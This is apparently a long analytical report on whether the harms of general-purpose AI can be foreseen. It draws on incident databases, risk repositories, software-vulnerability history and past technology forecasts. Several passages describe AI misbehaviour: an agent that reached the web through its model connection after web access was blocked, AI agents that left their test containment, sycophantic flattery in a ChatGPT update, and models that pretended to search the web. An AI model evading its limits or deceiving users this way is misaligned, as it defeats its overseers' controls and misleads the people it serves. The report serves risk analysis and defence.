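CaMeL was the only one of these defences to stop every attack in both tests, but it reduced the agent's usefulness by more than half in the everyday apps and to zero on the open-ended tasks. On command-line work, Wang and colleagues found that it again stopped every attack but reduced usefulness from 82.2% to zero. They note that problems delivering the attacks to CaMeL also affected its results, so some attacks may have failed because they never reached the agent. DRIFT looked almost as secure against fixed attacks, but more than a fifth of adaptive attacks succeeded.

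How much a fixed plan reduces an agent's usefulness therefore depends on the job. A firm whose agent pays routine bills could accept a fixed plan with little inconvenience. A fixed plan is much less helpful for an agent that has to respond to whatever it finds, and that flexibility is a large part of what makes general-purpose AI useful. Ma and colleagues found a related problem with vague requests. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions a message contained than when the user specified the action. Defences that restrict an agent's actions require information about what the user wants, which such a request doesn't provide.

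A fixed plan also doesn't protect the firm from false information. If a supplier inflates an invoice, the agent can follow its plan exactly and still pay too much. Wang and colleagues don't count this as prompt injection, because a supplier is entitled to state the amount of its own bill. The firm needs another safeguard, such as a payment limit or a check against the original order.

Engineers also have to know everything that a permission allows. In one experiment, Shekkizhar and colleagues asked a group of agents to find out who had won the 2026 football World Cup, but blocked their web access. One agent found the answer anyway, because the connection to OpenAI that it needed to run its model also let it search the web.

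## Incidents and uses observed after release

Once people are using an AI system, analysts can compare the harms that occur with those listed beforehand. A harm can surprise a developer for four reasons: nobody had described it (unnamed), someone had described it but the developer left it off the list (unlisted), the developer listed it but never checked for it (untested), or the developer checked for it and reached the wrong conclusion (misjudged).

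Only unnamed harms, the ones nobody identified before release, are direct evidence that nobody can list the harms of general-purpose AI in advance. A developer could have caught an unlisted harm by reading other people's lists, and an untested one by running a test. But unlisted harms matter as much as unnamed ones to anyone relying on a single developer's risk estimate, because the estimate leaves out both.

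### Records of what went wrong

The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the news, of harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Its incident numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. The AIAAIC repository holds more than 2,200 incidents, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). The largest collection is the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, builds automatically from news articles. In early December 2026 it held about 19,565 incidents and hazards. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm. Six of the nine entries dated December 2 were hazards, including a warning from Elon Musk that AI could cause human extinction.

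*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that definitions of an incident differ in whether they include harm that didn't happen, so the totals aren't comparable. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the three collections, kept only events in which AI had contributed to actual harm, and merged reports of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026.

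The number of reports has grown quickly. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) reports that the OECD monitor's count rose from about 20 a month in 2018 to a peak of 844 in early 2024. More harm, more use of AI and more press attention could each produce such a rise. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

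The record also depends on what the editors look for. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, compared with 108 between November and January. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election prompted a search for earlier cases there. About a tenth of the new entries concern Kosovo, a share that reflects the search rather than how often AI causes harm there.

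A Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report describes a new kind of case would be unreliable for such a collection of reports. Searching for more cases of a familiar kind adds reports but no new kinds, so the estimate falls even if nothing in the world has changed.

Regulators can also distort the record of incidents. In simulations by Cebrian and colleagues, supervisors who dealt with the highest-priority reports first were good at reducing the severe risks that experts had identified, but they neglected problems reported by ordinary users, who might then stop reporting.

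### How much each list covers

The largest collection of published lists is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues created by extracting risks from other people's frameworks (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). The March 2026 version sorts 1,725 risks from 74 documents into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The average document covered eight subdomains, with a range of one to 20. Only 7% of documents covered risks from interactions among AI systems, and 3% covered the welfare of AI systems.

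An analyst who started from one typical document would find nothing on two-thirds of the subdomains, although other people had named all of them. This is a strong reason to combine lists before concluding that a harm was unforeseeable.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added nine frameworks and about 200 risks. The number of categories has grown much more slowly, as it did for agents' failures. The original version drew 23 subdomains from 43 documents, and 31 more documents have added only one, for risks from multiple agents. But the researchers fitted new risks into the existing scheme where they could, which partly explains the slow growth.

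### Do real incidents fit the categories?

Allmendinger and colleagues used two language models to assign each incident to one of the repository's 24 subdomains. The 1,901 incidents they studied in detail fell into 22 of these. This may overstate the subdomains' coverage, because the researchers instructed the models to choose the subdomain that fitted best, and one option, "lack of capability or robustness", can accommodate almost any malfunction.

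That subdomain was also the most common in *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset built from news reports, where it accounted for 20% of incidents. The six most common subdomains together accounted for 76%. Most reported incidents therefore fall into a few kinds, although that may be partly because some of them are so broad.

The repository's own incident tracker has the same limitation. An incident can fit a scheme without clearly fitting any one category, but MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the tracker's language model must choose a single category in each scheme. In a pilot with ten incidents, two expert reviewers disagreed about some of the classifications before discussing them.

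A better test allows for harms that fit no existing category. *GPS-Bench* (2026) gave its classifier an "other" option when sorting 26 incident reports, but its categories were meant to cover only governance failures. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) tried to match workplace risks to an existing list and created new categories where it found no match, ending with 15 main categories and 44 subcategories. Only 233 of its 8,589 cases were real incidents or observed failures, and the rest were generated scenarios. Neither study reliably estimates the share of real AI harms that nobody had named beforehand.

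Whether a harm counts as named in advance also depends on how precise the description had to be. In one case in the data, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 Amazon workers went to hospital. "A robot damages a container of something hazardous" is an obvious entry on a list for a warehouse, and it would have been enough to prompt a precaution, even though nobody could be expected to list the exact scenario. Like Kaplan and Garrick's "pipe break", the entry covers many specific accidents.

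### What companies had disclosed beforehand

With hindsight, a reader can easily find an entry among the repository's 1,725 risks that seems to predict a given incident. Many of the incidents also happened before the repository existed, so a fairer test would compare dated lists only with incidents that came later.

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission have to report the risks that investors would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 incidents, each involving a company that had filed such a report both before and after the incident. In 45% of cases, the company had disclosed the type of risk involved before the incident. In 50%, it disclosed that risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing.

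In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about harmful AI content but not about damage to the press.

The table gives the percentage of incidents for which the company never disclosed a matching risk. This percentage depends on how closely the filing has to match the incident. System failures include errors and security flaws, and harms to society include disinformation and the concentration of power.

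| What counts as a match | All incidents | System failures | Harms to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same subdomain (of 24) | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| The same domain (of 7) | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any harm from AI | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Merging the 24 subdomains into seven domains reduces the share of undisclosed harms to society from 98% to 58%, even though the companies' disclosures are the same. For example, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counts as a warning about damage to the whole information environment.

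Even the top row may overstate how much the companies disclosed. In a sample of 94 incidents that counted as disclosed, the researchers' main coding model judged that the filing described the right kind of harm in 89. But 43 of those 89 descriptions were general statements. Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed", for example, was matched to an incident in which Bing Chat made things up, though it is too vague to use for estimating a probability or designing a test.

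The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, mainly because many companies began to mention AI risks at about the same time, after ChatGPT's release. They were seldom responding to their own mistakes, since only 6% of new disclosures came within a year of an incident of the same type at the same company.

Companies write these filings for investors, so a risk missing from them may still have been on an engineer's list. The study covered only companies that file with the commission, which excluded OpenAI and Anthropic. The results therefore show that companies often leave known types of harm off one important list, but they don't measure how often safety teams overlook those harms.

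Developers' documentation also has gaps. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 460,000 model cards, the documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and most of those sections still contained the unfilled template. Malicious use made up 22% of the harms in the AI Incident Database and 17% of the risks that researchers had described, but only 4% of the risks that developers mentioned.

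Rao and colleagues call this a blind spot, and for developers it probably is one. The percentages alone don't prove it, since one well-written entry on fraud may cover thousands of frauds. They do show that both groups had named the harms, at least under the general heading of malicious use.

### Estimating how many harms are on no list

The overlap between two lists can provide an estimate of how many items are missing from both. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and count the marked ones. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

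For lists of harms, suppose one team names n₁ harms, another names n₂, and m appear on both. If the teams worked independently and every harm was equally easy to think of, the share of the second list that also appears on the first should be about the same as the share of all harms on the first list:

m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N, so N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where N is the total number of harms. If each team names 40 and they share 16, the estimate is 40 × 40 / 16 = 100. The two lists contain 64 different harms between them, so about 36 are on neither.

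Now suppose there really are 100 harms, but the second team copies 20 entries from the first list before thinking of 20 more. Of the 80 harms it hasn't yet included, 20 are on the first list, so about five of its new entries will match by chance. The lists then share 25 entries, and the estimate falls to

40 × 40 / 25 = 64

The lists now contain 55 different harms, so the formula gives an estimate of nine missing harms when the true number is 45. If the second team copied the whole list, the estimated total would be 40 × 40 / 40 = 40, and no harms would seem to be missing.

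Copying is common. Rao and colleagues found that 96% of the risk sections on model cards were exact duplicates. Researchers who write their own lists also read one another's work, and the MIT repository's categories come from an earlier list by researchers at DeepMind.

Even teams that never communicate will share more harms than chance predicts if some harms are easier to think of than others, and this makes the estimated total too low. Two documents that each chose eight of the 24 subdomains at random would share about 2.7 on average (8 × 8 / 24). If they shared five because both included the popular topics, the estimate would be about 13 (8 × 8 / 5), roughly half the true number. The estimate also leaves out harms that nobody can imagine, since they can't appear on either list.

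Inconsistent wording causes the opposite error. Slattery and colleagues note that "privacy" can mean a model leaking its training data or a government spying on people, and that different terms can describe the same risk. If analysts miss a match between two entries, m is too small and the estimated total is too high. Capture-recapture is therefore more useful as a warning than as a measurement. If carefully matched lists by separate teams barely overlap, many risks are probably missing, but a large overlap is only weak evidence that the lists are complete.

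### Three harms that developers could have known about

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged some users' anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. According to the company's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in its standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

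Sycophancy was already a recognised risk, so a longer list of risks would not have helped. Anthropic's researchers had published measurements of it in 2023, and OpenAI had written guidelines instructing its models to avoid it. But OpenAI did not test for it, and partly misjudged the harm by giving more weight to the favourable figures than to the testers' unease.

Harms to people who treat chatbots as companions are harder to classify, because developers had handled them differently. Eleven of the 148 incidents in Atherton's roundup belong to a group that includes self-harm, delusions and violence. In a separate case in the database, the parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking before his death. Many of these reports are allegations that no court has ruled on.

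The general danger had been described well before most of these cases. DeepMind's 2021 list included the risk that people might rely too much on systems that seemed human, and the MIT repository includes emotional dependence on AI. Yet Allmendinger and colleagues found that Alphabet, Meta and Snap had largely left such risks from their chatbots out of their filings. At OpenAI, the problem was more a lack of testing. The company had discussed emotional reliance in its August 2024 report on GPT-4o, but announced only in October 2025 that it would make the subject part of its standard safety tests.

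The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* notes that in 2026, AI agents from several leading developers left the environments meant to contain them during tests. People had discussed this danger for years, and the test environments existed partly because of it. Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, reports that in one incident the network isolation was weaker than assumed for the test. This was therefore a misjudged risk, and the mistake concerned the strength of the barrier as well as the abilities of the agent.

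All three of these harms had names, but they are a poor sample because they are well known, and a harm without a name is less likely to make the news. The best example of an unnamed harm may be the calculator hacking in OpenAI's models, which pretended to search the web, though even that would fit under "deceives users about its use of tools". The cases show that naming a harm is often not enough to prevent it, but nobody can estimate from them how many harms remain unnamed.

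### What people use chatbots for

Developers could anticipate more harms if they knew what people do with their systems. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than a million conversations and found that nearly 80% were for practical guidance, finding information or writing. A risk assessment that covered these three purposes well would cover most of what people ask for.

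The remaining fifth still amounts to billions of messages, since users were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion a week by July 2025. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, but that is about 340 million a week. Another 0.4%, or about 70 million a week, were for games and role play. These categories are close to the uses that led to the companion-chatbot cases, so a use can make up a small percentage of messages and still cause serious harm.

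The size of the long tail depends on how finely researchers divide the uses. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) automatically grouped a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude by topic. The largest category, building web and mobile applications, made up just over 10%. Much smaller groups included interpreting dreams, preparing for disasters and getting hints for crosswords. A broad category such as "practical guidance" can contain both a recipe and advice about chest pain, so knowing that it is common is of little use to a risk analyst. Automatic grouping is more helpful because it can reveal uses that nobody thought to list.

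The mix of uses also varies between groups of users. Cebrian and colleagues counted over 150,000 conversations flagged as toxic, or up to 15%, among the more than one million in WildChat. WildChat's users received free access in return for sharing their conversations and may not resemble ordinary customers.

Once a developer knows about a small category of use, it can test that category much more efficiently. Suppose one in 10,000 messages about relationships leads to a harmful answer. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, that would be about 34,000 harmful answers a week. A random sample of a million messages would include 19,000 about relationships and perhaps two of the harmful answers. A sample of a million messages about relationships would include about 100 harmful answers, enough for the developer to see what the failures had in common.

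## What software security learned from sorting vulnerabilities into classes

Software engineers have spent decades managing flaws that nobody can list in full, because programmers add new ones every day and many go unnoticed for years. Banks, hospitals and phone networks depend on software anyway, partly because engineers can sometimes remove a whole class of flaws without finding every example.

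### Single flaws and classes of flaw

A security flaw reported in a widely used program usually receives a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). CVE-2026-26980, for example, is a flaw in Ghost, a program for publishing websites. A second catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), describes vulnerability classes, or groups of flaws that share a cause. The Ghost flaw's class is SQL injection. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a CVE record corresponds to one particular broken pipe, and a CWE entry to the row labelled "pipe break".

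MITRE, the non-profit that maintains CWE, ranks the classes every year. Its *CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) draws on 39,080 CVE records. MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights* (2025) counts 571 classes in the same data, an average of about 68 records per class, but the flaws are far from evenly spread. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025), cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in other visitors' browsers, came first and SQL injection came second.

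MITRE's ranking reflects severity as well as frequency, so it doesn't show what share of flaws falls in each class. A smaller list, published by Anthropic (2026), gives some idea of the shares. It covers flaws that Anthropic's Claude models have found in open-source software, meaning programs whose code anyone can read. In early November 2026 the list had 95 CVE records, and 65 of them (68%) were of three closely related kinds: reading outside the memory reserved for some data, writing outside it, and using memory after the program has released it. The share is probably lower for software in general, because many of the listed programs are written in C or C++, languages that allow such mistakes.

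### Removing a class without finding its members

Engineers call these three kinds memory-safety errors. Suppose a C program reserves 32 bytes for a name and copies in whatever it receives. An attacker who sends 200 bytes overwrites the memory that follows and may be able to take control of the program. The programmer can prevent this by checking the length first, but has to remember to do so at every similar point in a program that may have millions of lines of code.

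In a memory-safe language such as Rust, programmers no longer have to remember to prevent these mistakes themselves. The compiler, which turns code into a working program, rejects code that could use released memory, and the finished program checks lengths as it runs. These rules apply to every line, including lines no security expert has read, so nobody has to know where the mistakes would occur.

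Google has used Rust in its Android operating system for several years. ThreatDown reports that Android had 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and 85 in 2022, and The Hacker News (2025) reports fewer than 50 in 2024. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% to 24% of all Android flaws over six years, and Google (2025) reports that their share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. Google also found about 1,000 times fewer memory-safety flaws per line in its Rust code than in its C and C++ code. The shorter time people have had to search the newer code could hardly explain a difference that large.

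The main drawbacks are that programmers have to learn a new language and that old C code remains until someone replaces it. Google made up for some of the extra work because its engineers had to withdraw Rust changes a quarter as often as other changes and spent 25% less time reviewing them.

The fix isn't perfect, because Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks when they need direct control of memory. *Rust in Android*, a forum summary of Google's results, mentions a memory-safety flaw in Rust code that engineers caught shortly before release. Rust also does little about other classes of flaw, which is a larger gap. One flaw on Anthropic's list, in a security library called wolfSSL, let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a fake bank site would have looked genuine. Rust's checks don't prevent this kind of flaw because, in any language, programmers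 have to specify which certificates a program should trust.

SQL injection has a simpler remedy. Many websites store information in a database and retrieve it with commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program inserts a visitor's text directly into the command. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database runs it and may return every customer's record. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a blank for the visitor's text and sends the text separately, so the database treats that text as data even if it contains SQL.

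Parameterised queries take almost no extra work in a new program, but in an old one somebody has to find and rewrite each unsafe command. They also don't protect column or table names, because a placeholder can only hold a value. Anthropic's list includes an injection flaw in a health-information system that arose from an unquoted column name.

A class of vulnerability can remain among the most common even when engineers know exactly how to remove it. SQL injection still ranks second on MITRE's list more than 20 years after programmers learned how to prevent it, and the gaps above don't explain why. A more likely reason is that each programmer has to choose the safe method, whereas a Rust programmer gets the safe method by default and has to deliberately choose the unsafe one.

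### Do the flaws run out?

If a program starts with a fixed number of flaws and people fix the ones they find, discoveries should slow down. For example, if it has 100 flaws and people find a fifth of the remaining ones each year, they will find 20 in the first year, 16 in the second and about 13 in the third. If the rate of discovery stays constant instead, the program may have so many flaws that fixing them hardly reduces the number left.

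*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) looked for this slowdown in a US government database of flaws. Rescorla fitted trends to the number of flaws found each quarter in four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). None showed a significant decline. A second analysis grouped 1,391 flaws by when they had entered the software. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

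Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. This doesn't show that the rate was constant, because 39 flaws over about three years are too few to reveal a gradual decline. The database also didn't record when each flaw entered a program, so Rescorla inferred the date from the earliest version listed as affected.

*Milk or Wine*, a 2006 study by Ozment and Schechter, avoided this problem by tracing each flaw through the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers were known for their attention to security. In seven and a half years, people reported 140 flaws, of which 87 had been present at the start. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Ozment and Schechter fitted a model to the data and estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws,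 which implies that about 42 remained.

The decline was slow. Half of the original flaws that people eventually reported had survived for at least 2.6 years. Ozment's earlier analysis, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), had suggested a faster decline, but the larger dataset corrected this. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox web browser. Both became less vulnerable over time, although newer code was not necessarily safer than older code.

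None of this evidence measures how hard people were looking for flaws. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that they had no measure of searchers' effort or skill, so reports might have fallen because fewer people were searching. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people fixing flaws in Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. The number of fixes may therefore depend as much on the size of the workforce as on the software.

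### What AI found in well-tested code

The search for software flaws sped up abruptly in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first month, and that several found flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. By comparison, Shi and colleagues collected 1,630 Firefox flaws from nine years, or about 180 a year.

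Miller (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that had survived repeated human reviews and automated tests. The flaw must have entered the system in about 1999, so it was there for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. A single flaw doesn't refute their estimate, which allowed for dozens of undiscovered ones. But the Firefox results suggest that when discoveries slow down, searchers may have run out of flaws that their methods can find while others remain in the code. Estimates for fuzzers go wrong for the same reason when the tool improves during the test.

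Critics have questioned the quality of these findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Five findings in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, yielded one real vulnerability. Schneier's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* objected that Anthropic had withheld details and that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws. The objections about severity are fair, but most of the flaws are real. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 94.2%.

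Repairs have fallen behind reports of new flaws. Openwall (2026) recorded that by May 22 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software and knew of patches for 97. By November 2 it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches. The number of reported flaws with no known patch had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, though maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Public record-keeping is also strained. According to CIS's *Security Stagflation*, the US vulnerability database no longer adds details to every record.

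For anyone trying to list harms, the most useful result is that the AI models found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and the published ones all belong to known classes. Anthropic sorted the 95 CVE records into 19 named classes and one "other", which holds a single memory error. Eight of the classes appear only once, so a Good-Turing estimate gives about an 8% chance (8 ÷ 95) that the next record will add a class to Anthropic's list. But security engineers knew all eight, which include command injection and cross-site scripting, long before the search.

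That is good evidence that the classes cover most flaws. But even if the sample was random, by the rule of three, finding no new class among 95 flaws is compatible with about 3% of all flaws falling outside the existing classes. The models also learned about security from people's descriptions of past flaws, so they may be much better at finding familiar kinds than unfamiliar ones.

### How many flaws attackers use

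The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Aviatrix (2026) counted 1,612 entries on June 5, 2026, and Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9* reports that the list contains 0.5% of all published flaws.

The true share is higher. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) warns that such lists may be incomplete, and Cyentia found that 94% of flaws with signs of exploitation were missing from CISA's list. If CISA's entries are the other 6%, attackers have exploited about 8% of published flaws (0.5% ÷ 0.06). Cyber Security News cites studies that put the share at about 5%. The estimates therefore range from 0.5% to about 8%, depending on what counts as evidence of exploitation.

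Exploitation has grown much more slowly than discovery. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) used a longer list kept by the security company VulnCheck, which added 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. The additions equalled 1.4% of the flaws published in the same period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI.

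These figures suggest that attackers already had more flaws than they could use. Garrity cautions that attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after it is published, so the recent percentages will rise. They could rise further if AI makes it easier to turn a flaw into a working attack.

About 23% of the 495 vulnerabilities show evidence of exploitation on or before the day they were published. Patching came too late to prevent those first attacks, but it could still protect people the attackers had not yet reached.

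The largest classes of vulnerabilities aren't always the most harmful, so an analyst who ranked them by size could put the most effort in the wrong place. In *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (Lagonsin, 2026), a security executive points out that cross-site scripting is very common among published flaws but ranks near the bottom among those that attackers exploit. Memory-safety errors and command injection rank much higher among exploited flaws because they can give an attacker control of the whole system.

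### How often a new class appears

A vulnerability class that nobody has thought of is software's closest equivalent to a missing row in a risk table. Each class in the following table came from an assumption that engineers had relied on without checking. The dates show roughly when each class became widely known.

| Class | Date | The assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 1998 | Text that a visitor types will only ever be text |
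| Format-string flaws | About 2000 | Text chosen for display can't alter a program's memory |
| Rowhammer | 2014 | Reading one part of memory leaves the rest unchanged |
| Spectre and Meltdown | 2018 | Work that a processor discards leaves no trace |
| Prompt injection | 2022 | An AI system can tell its user's instructions from other text |

Rowhammer is an attack on memory chips, which store data as electric charge in tightly packed rows of cells. If a program rapidly reads one row many thousands of times, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and change the data there. An attacker can use this to alter data that the program has no permission to access, even if all the software is correct. Rust doesn't prevent this, because its guarantees hold only if the memory works.

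Spectre and Meltdown exploit a shortcut in which a processor guesses what a program will do next, starts the work early and discards the result if the guess was wrong. The discarded work still affects which data the processor keeps in fast memory, and an attacker can measure the resulting differences in speed to work out a password or encryption key. Most fast processors in use when the flaws were disclosed had at least one of them. Some of the fixes slowed computers down, and a full remedy required new chips.

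There were signs of both hardware problems beforehand. Manufacturers knew that memory cells could disturb one another, and by 2005 researchers had shown that a processor's store of recent data could leak encryption keys. In the terms used earlier for AI incidents, these harms had been misjudged more than they had gone unnamed.

Five new classes in the 28 years from 1998 to 2026 is about one every five or six years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next ten years is

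1 − e^(−10/5.6) ≈ 83%

This estimate is rough, since the table includes only famous cases and a finer division would produce many more. But it shows that someone planning a system to last ten years should expect a kind of flaw that isn't yet in the catalogue.

Most of the harm on record has come from old classes. CISA found that 41.5% of the exploited flaws it reviewed belonged to long-established ones. Lagonsin describes these as classes that experts had called "unforgivable" nearly two decades ago, while Oligo Security describes them as "stubborn" classes that have been on MITRE's list every year since at least 2019. By either description, engineers knew about them well before the attacks. New classes can account for at most the other 58.5%, and probably for far less, because that remainder also includes old classes that were missing from the list in some years. Attacks on real victims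 have rarely, if ever, depended on Rowhammer or Spectre, and the main burden of both has been defending against them.

However, every class that is now well known was once undiscovered. An analyst who assessed the risks of online databases in 1997 would have left out SQL injection, which was still second on MITRE's list in 2025. The flaw in Ghost, the only one from Project Glasswing that attackers were known to have exploited by July 2026, was also an SQL injection. Omitting an undiscovered class usually makes little difference to a risk estimate over one or two years, but over several decades that class may become one of the largest.

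### Flaws that a model learns

The software around an AI system has the same kinds of flaws as other software, and the same defenses work. VulnCheck identified 28 exploited flaws in AI products such as tools for building agents. Attackers used one of these tools, LangFlow, to steal login details and install cryptocurrency miners, as they might have done on any badly protected server. Patches, monitoring and limits on what an agent can do help even when nobody can list the attacks in advance.

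Whole classes of flaws are harder to remove from an AI model than from conventional software, because training produces the model's behaviour and there is no faulty line for a programmer to correct. A compiler can reject every program that breaks a rule about memory, but nobody has a tool that rejects every model that might give dangerous advice. Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but language models have no counterpart to the parameterised query. Retraining can make a failure rarer but not impossible. Repairs are also difficult to confirm. A programmer can read the corrected code and repeat the attack, whereas a model that refuses a harmful request may still answer a reworded version.

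Software security also depends on being able to recover. Suppose a system has 500 undiscovered flaws, each with an independent 1% chance of leading to a successful attack before someone fixes it. About five attacks will succeed, and a company with backups and insurance can usually survive them. The chance that none succeeds is only

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

If a single successful attack would cause irreversible harm, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen, a 1% exploitation rate is still too high, and a patch afterwards can't undo the damage. Before the first attempt, defenders would have to block something that every such attack requires.

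## Whether the harms of earlier general-purpose technologies were foreseen

Electricity, the car and computer networks are general-purpose technologies: people use them across most of the economy and adapt them to many purposes. As with general-purpose AI, nobody could list all their uses in advance. Their harms are now on record, so historians can check which ones anyone expected.

### Three meanings of "foreseen"

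"Foreseen" can mean that someone predicted a harm, that informed people took the warning seriously, or that decision-makers acted on it. Decades may pass between the warning and the action. In 1975 the network engineer Jon Postel pointed out that a computer on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, had no way to refuse unwanted messages. Email providers were filtering junk mail by the late 1990s, and the US Congress passed a law against it in 2003.

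Finding that someone once mentioned a harm proves little. Suppose 1,000 people write about a new technology, and each has a 0.5% chance of mentioning a particular harm, if only by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

A commenter on the forum page *Futurism's Track Record* made the same point about pulp science fiction, which was so plentiful that a reader can find a plausible match for almost any later invention. People also made opposite predictions, so a historian could find someone who was right whatever happened. Elon University lists an increase in crime among the effects that nineteenth-century writers expected from the telephone, while some journalists and reformers of the time expected the telephone to defeat crime.

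Knowing an outcome also makes it seem more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated the ending they were given as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

### How often old forecasts came true

A fairer test is to collect forecasts regardless of what they predicted, then check them against what happened. Several researchers tried this in the 1970s and 1980s, in studies called retrospective technology assessments. *A retrospective technology assessment* (Coates and Finn, 1979) examined the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool published a study of the telephone in 1983.

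Pool collected 186 predictions about the telephone, made over 65 years. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) says Pool sorted them into four groups: uses of the telephone, changes in society, uses together with the changes they would bring, and everything else. Some forecasters did well and others badly. The best considered the market as well as the technology. This presumably helped because a forecaster could know that a wire can carry a voice without knowing who would pay for the service.

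Book and Frontani used the same method on 244 predictions about the internet from 1993 to 1995. People had correctly expected to check bank records and buy airline tickets online, and some had warned that the internet would not protect privacy. But Book and Frontani didn't calculate a success rate, because most of the predictions were too vague to mark as right or wrong.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions made by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Specialists predicted the future of their own field no better than other people did. Accuracy ranged from 18% for 22 forecasts about housing to 78% in the best field, according to O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*. Wise also found that people predicted the effects of a technology significantly less accurately than they predicted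 the technology itself, which is discouraging for anyone trying to list harms in advance.

Forecasts about information technology have been more accurate than most. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought likely by 2000. A panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of these forecasts correct, according to Coefficient Giving, an American funder of research. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) notes that the share was about 80% in computing and communications and below half in every other field. Similarly, in the paper's own sample of military forecasts, those about sensors, command systems and cyber warfare had an average accuracy of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles.

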